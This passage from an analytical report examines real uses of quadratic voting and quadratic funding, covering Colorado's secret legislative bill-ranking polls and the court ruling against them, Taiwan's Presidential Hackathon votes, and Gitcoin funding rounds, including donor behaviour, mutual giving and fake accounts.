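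The judge rejected both arguments in January 2024. Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024) holds that Colorado's open meetings law covers the process of making policy, including ranking bills, as well as the final decision. Sending individual votes to an outside company, which reported the totals back, amounted to a meeting held in stages. The company had deleted the individual ballots, so the public could not learn how its representatives had voted. The judge did not object to the squared price and called quadratic voting useful and lawful as long as legislators use it openly.

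The Democratic leaders said they were disappointed and described the tool as a way to bring "fairness, equity and inclusion" to state spending (The Colorado Sun, 2024). They could have kept quadratic voting and published the ballots. Instead, they sent members an online form that April asking for their top bills in three categories (KUNC, *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities*, 2024), and published every member's choices. About $25 million was available for more than 200 proposals. Goodland, in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want*, describes this survey as a replacement for quadratic voting.

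Park and Rivest recommended hiding how many votes each person buys, so that nobody can bribe or threaten voters and then check that they obeyed. McCluskie defended anonymity for a similar reason, saying that it let legislators express their views without pressure from colleagues. But legislators vote on behalf of other people, who need to see the votes to hold them to account. The theory of secret ballots does not resolve this conflict, and any legislature under a similar law would have to give up the protection of secrecy.

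It is still unclear whether the polls changed which bills passed. According to KUNC, higher-ranked bills typically pass at higher rates, but popular bills would probably do so without a poll. In 2023 the legislature approved an "In God We Trust" licence plate even though it had ranked at the bottom of the Democrats' list.

### Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon

Taiwan has used quadratic voting with the general public in its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly competition in which teams of officials and citizens propose ways to improve public services. In *"Quadratic Voting" and "Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax"*, Tang and Peng (2019) announced that the competition had adopted quadratic voting that year. Audrey Tang, then a government minister, later said in an interview that the organisers used it online and in a face-to-face panel.

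The Presidential Hackathon still used quadratic voting in 2026. According to its voters' manual, *民眾票選操作說明手冊* (2026), each person gets 99 points and spends the square of the number of votes they cast for a proposal. Voters must first verify their identity on a government website, and they can change their votes until the poll closes. Ten votes for one proposal would take 100 points, so the maximum is nine. Someone who casts nine has 18 points left, enough for four votes for a second proposal and one each for two more.

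Judges choose the winners of the Presidential Hackathon, and the public vote counts towards part of the first-round score. The briefing for entrants, *宣傳徵件及應用講座說明會* (2026), schedules the vote for 1 to 10 September and includes the result in each proposal's score for social impact. That score makes up 40% of the first round, which selects about 20 teams. Judges then pick five winning teams after watching presentations, and each receives NT$200,000.

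| Vote | Budget per voter | What the organisers kept secret | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado House Democrats, 2019 | 100 tokens | Individual votes | Advice to party leaders |
| Colorado caucus polls, 2021 to 2023 | 100 credits | Individual votes | Advice to party leaders |
| Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, 2026 | 99 points | Not specified in the voters' manual | Part of one score in the first round |

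None of these votes used money, and none was binding. The same is probably true of smaller uses, such as when the city council of Gramado, Brazil, set its priorities for the year. So the theorem for large populations, which assumes that voters pay with money and that the result is binding, has not been tested in a public vote.

Turnout in Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon has been modest for a country of 23 million people. The 2020 results list 10,713 participants, of whom 9,536 voted. Presidential Hackathon (2022) lists 5,400 participants, and Presidential Hackathon (2023) lists 6,824.

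### What the 2024 ballots looked like

The organisers also publish the number of supporters and votes for every proposal, which shows how people used the squared price. Presidential Hackathon (2024) lists 7,267 participants and 163 entries. The table shows the five entries with the most votes.

| Proposal | Supporters | Votes | Votes per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts for older people | 1,742 | 15,082 | 8.7 |
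| Medication safety assistant | 763 | 5,808 | 7.6 |
| Medicine delivery | 437 | 3,477 | 8.0 |
| Dementia care network | 485 | 3,217 | 6.6 |
| Water and power resilience | 355 | 2,926 | 8.2 |
| All 163 entries | 12,905 | 69,328 | 5.4 |

The last row counts a person once for each entry they supported, so the average participant supported only 1.8 entries. Participants could have cast many more votes in total by spreading their points more widely. With 99 points, a person can cast one vote for each of 99 entries, but only nine votes for a single entry.

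The leading proposal received more than a fifth of all the votes. If voters had 99 points in 2024 as well, at least 1,146 of its 1,742 supporters must have cast the maximum of nine votes to reach its total. This suggests that the team mobilised people who had little interest in the other entries. It does not suggest fraud, because people can legitimately ask their friends to vote. But such voters spend nearly all their points on one proposal whether they care about it a little or a lot, so their votes are a poor measure of how strongly they feel.

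The squared price also made little difference to the ranking. The eight proposals with the most supporters were also the eight with the most votes, in the same order except that the third and fourth were swapped. Of the 20 proposals with the most votes, 19 were among the 21 with the most supporters. A ballot on which people ticked the proposals they liked might have produced almost the same list, although people might have ticked more proposals if ticks had been free.

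Some votes seem to have involved little thought. One entry had only a placeholder for a title, yet 60 people gave it a total of 98 votes. It had more supporters than each of 104 other entries.

The judges limit the harm that such votes can do. The medicine delivery team came third in the public vote and became one of the year's winners. The 2026 briefing reports that the health ministry has since started delivering medicine by drone. That is a success for the competition, but it is not evidence that quadratic voting picks good projects, because judges chose the winners.

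### From hackathon votes to funding rounds

Organisers have also tried quadratic funding at hackathons. In March 2021 the hackathon organiser DoraHacks used it to divide a $14,000 prize pool in Beijing. At its earlier events, each team and each judge had cast three votes, and teams could not vote for themselves. Under quadratic funding, the wider community decided by giving to the teams it liked. Taiwan's government ran a round with participants in the Presidential Hackathon. In a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said that the experiment had helped to legitimise quadratic funding, which was much newer to Taiwan than quadratic voting. Neither account compares the funded projects with those that another rule would have funded.

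Gitcoin has by far the longest record. It began its rounds in 2019, held them every two or three months at first, and had closed eight by December 2020. By 2022 it had distributed more than $60 million to over 3,000 open-source projects. The early rounds only scaled matches down to fit the pool. By Round 12 Gitcoin had added a cap on each project's match, and by late 2023 it had also added identity checks and reduced the matching for donors with similar habits.

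These changes make it hard to learn much from comparing rounds. If a later round spread its money more evenly, the cause could be the formula, the cap, the identity checks, or a different mix of donors and projects.

### How donors gave in two Gitcoin rounds

Pasquini analysed every gift in two rounds from late 2020. Each round had several project categories, each with its own matching pool. People gave in digital currency, and the amounts below are in DAI, which is designed to be worth one US dollar.

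| | Round 7, September to October | Round 8, December |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 249 | 444 |
| Donors | 1,234 | 4,953 |
| Matching pools, all categories | 500,000 DAI | 500,000 DAI |
| Average gift | 25 DAI | about 30 DAI |
| Ideal matches compared with the pool, three main categories | 12 to 20 times | 50 to 120 times |

In Round 7, half of the gifts were below 5 DAI and 80% were below 10, while only 3% exceeded 100. The few large gifts raised the average, but it was still about a third of the $73 per backer that technology projects received on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The average donor supported nearly seven projects, and one in five supported more than ten.

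One would expect people who know that a few dollars can attract a large match to make small gifts to many projects. Such gifts are also expensive for the sponsor, because the ideal match grows with the number of pairs of donors. The rounds lasted more than two weeks, but the ideal matches exceeded the pool in less than four days in the main categories, and by the second day in a few categories. The organisers had not yet paid out any money, but from then on, a gift that raised one project's match lowered the matches of others in the same category.

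The shortage can grow quickly. In Round 8, the number of donors quadrupled while the total pool stayed the same, so the matching money per donor fell from about 405 DAI to 101. Pasquini estimates that in some categories, sponsors would have needed 20 to 50 times as much money to pay the full amount set by the formula.

### What the gifts imply about value

Pasquini uses the gifts to estimate how unevenly the projects were funded. If donors are selfish, know what others will give and choose the gifts that are best for themselves, each gift reveals the donor's marginal benefit. The sum of these benefits across a project's donors is how much they would value another dollar for that project. A limited pool does the most good when this sum is the same for every project, so a wide spread suggests waste.

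| Category | Ideal matches compared with the pool | Implied value of another dollar, average | Standard deviation across projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matic, Round 7 | 2 times | $1.93 | $0.11 |
| Community, Round 7 | 12 times | $5.89 | $2.61 |
| Community, Round 8 | 120 times | $25.11 | $21.21 |
| Liftoff, Round 8 | 0.2 times | $0.23 | $0.08 |

The spread was widest where money was scarcest, as the theory predicts. The Liftoff category, by contrast, had so few donors that the pool was about five times the ideal matches. Based on these figures, another dollar was worth only 23 cents.

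These figures estimate value only if donors behaved as the model assumes. The calculation works backwards from the gifts, so it would produce a figure for each project even if donors had ignored the match. Someone who gives $5 to each of ten projects out of habit would appear to have weighed the benefit of each. The table is therefore good evidence of how the formula treats different patterns of giving, but weak evidence of how much good the money did.

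### Whether donors responded to the match

Donors could see the shortage as it developed. Gitcoin's website showed each project's total so far and estimated how much matching money a new gift would attract. If donors took this information into account, they should have given less as matches shrank.

Pasquini compared gifts to the same project at different times and found that they shrank as ideal matches grew relative to the pool. When the ratio of ideal matches to the pool rose by 10, the square root of the average gift fell by about 0.3, from an overall average of 2.8, which means a typical gift fell by roughly a fifth. The relationship held in three of the four categories but not in infrastructure.

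Pasquini interprets this as a sign that donors noticed the shrinking match. But the ratio rose almost continuously during the round, so anything else that changed over time could have produced the same pattern. For example, the most enthusiastic supporters may have given first.

On 23 September, during Round 7, new sponsors unexpectedly raised the pools of the three main categories from 120,000 to 150,000 DAI each, while the Matic pool stayed at 50,000. This allowed a better test of whether donors respond to the match, because Matic served as a comparison group, which is rare in the records of quadratic funding. If donors do respond, gifts in the three main categories should have risen relative to gifts in Matic.

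Pasquini found no clear change. The extra money hardly altered the match, so this result doesn't prove that donors ignored it. Ideal matches were already many times larger than the pools and still growing, so the ratio of ideal matches to pools dipped slightly and then resumed its rise. A sponsor who wanted to learn how donors respond would need to vary the match much more, preferably at random.

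### Project owners who support one another

Some Gitcoin donors ran projects of their own, and quadratic funding gives such donors a reason to donate to each other's projects. In Pasquini's example, two project owners have the same amount to give and the sponsor pays the full match. Suppose each owner has $100 and counts the money their project receives as their own. If each gives the full $100 to their own project, they get no match and gain nothing. If each splits the $100 equally between the two projects, each project receives $200 and each owner gains $100.

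An owner can gain even more by cheating. If one owner keeps the whole $100 for their own project while the other splits theirs, the cheater gains $191 and the partner loses $50. As with traded votes, the prospect of future rounds can keep both owners cooperating, and Pasquini shows that this works when nobody knows which round will be the last.

Larger groups can tolerate many members who don't return the favour. An owner who spreads gifts over a group of 25 breaks even when only a fifth of the group reciprocates. A shortage of matching money makes the trade less attractive but does not end it. When the ideal matches total 20 times the pool, about 60% of the group must reciprocate for the owner to break even.

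To see how common such trades were, Pasquini checked whether teams gave back when members of another project's team gave to their project. About two in ten did. Pasquini calls this a lower bound in the introduction, because Gitcoin's records may not list every team member, but concludes in the results section that mutual support explains at most 20% of gifts. The lower bound is the safer reading of how often teams supported each other. The figure does not measure collusion, since people who build similar software often admire and depend on each other's work.

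A further test could have distinguished between the two explanations. Projects in different categories don't compete for matching funds because each category has its own pool, so owners who trade gifts strategically should prefer partners in other categories.

| Category | Share of projects in other categories | Share of mutual gifts that went to other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 67% | 71% |
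| Applications | 67% | 56% |
| Infrastructure | 77% | 76% |

Only the community projects show the predicted pattern, and the difference is small. Application developers did the reverse, keeping about 44% of their mutual gifts within their own category, compared with the 33% expected if category made no difference. This looks more like shared interests than strategy.

### Fake accounts and the organisers' response

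To defend against fake accounts, Gitcoin both removed accounts it suspected were fake, such as the 42% of wallets excluded from one 2024 round, and gave less weight to donations from accounts that behaved alike.

The 42% figure depends on Gitcoin's own test for fake wallets, which may have excluded some real people and presumably missed some fakes. The number of fake wallets is also a poor measure of the money at stake, because a thousand that give a few cents each to an unpopular project may move less of the matching pool than a dozen that give $50 each. To judge the defences, an organiser would need to investigate a random sample of accounts, including those that passed, and report how much matching money moved because the test excluded real people or accepted fakes, with a separate total for each.
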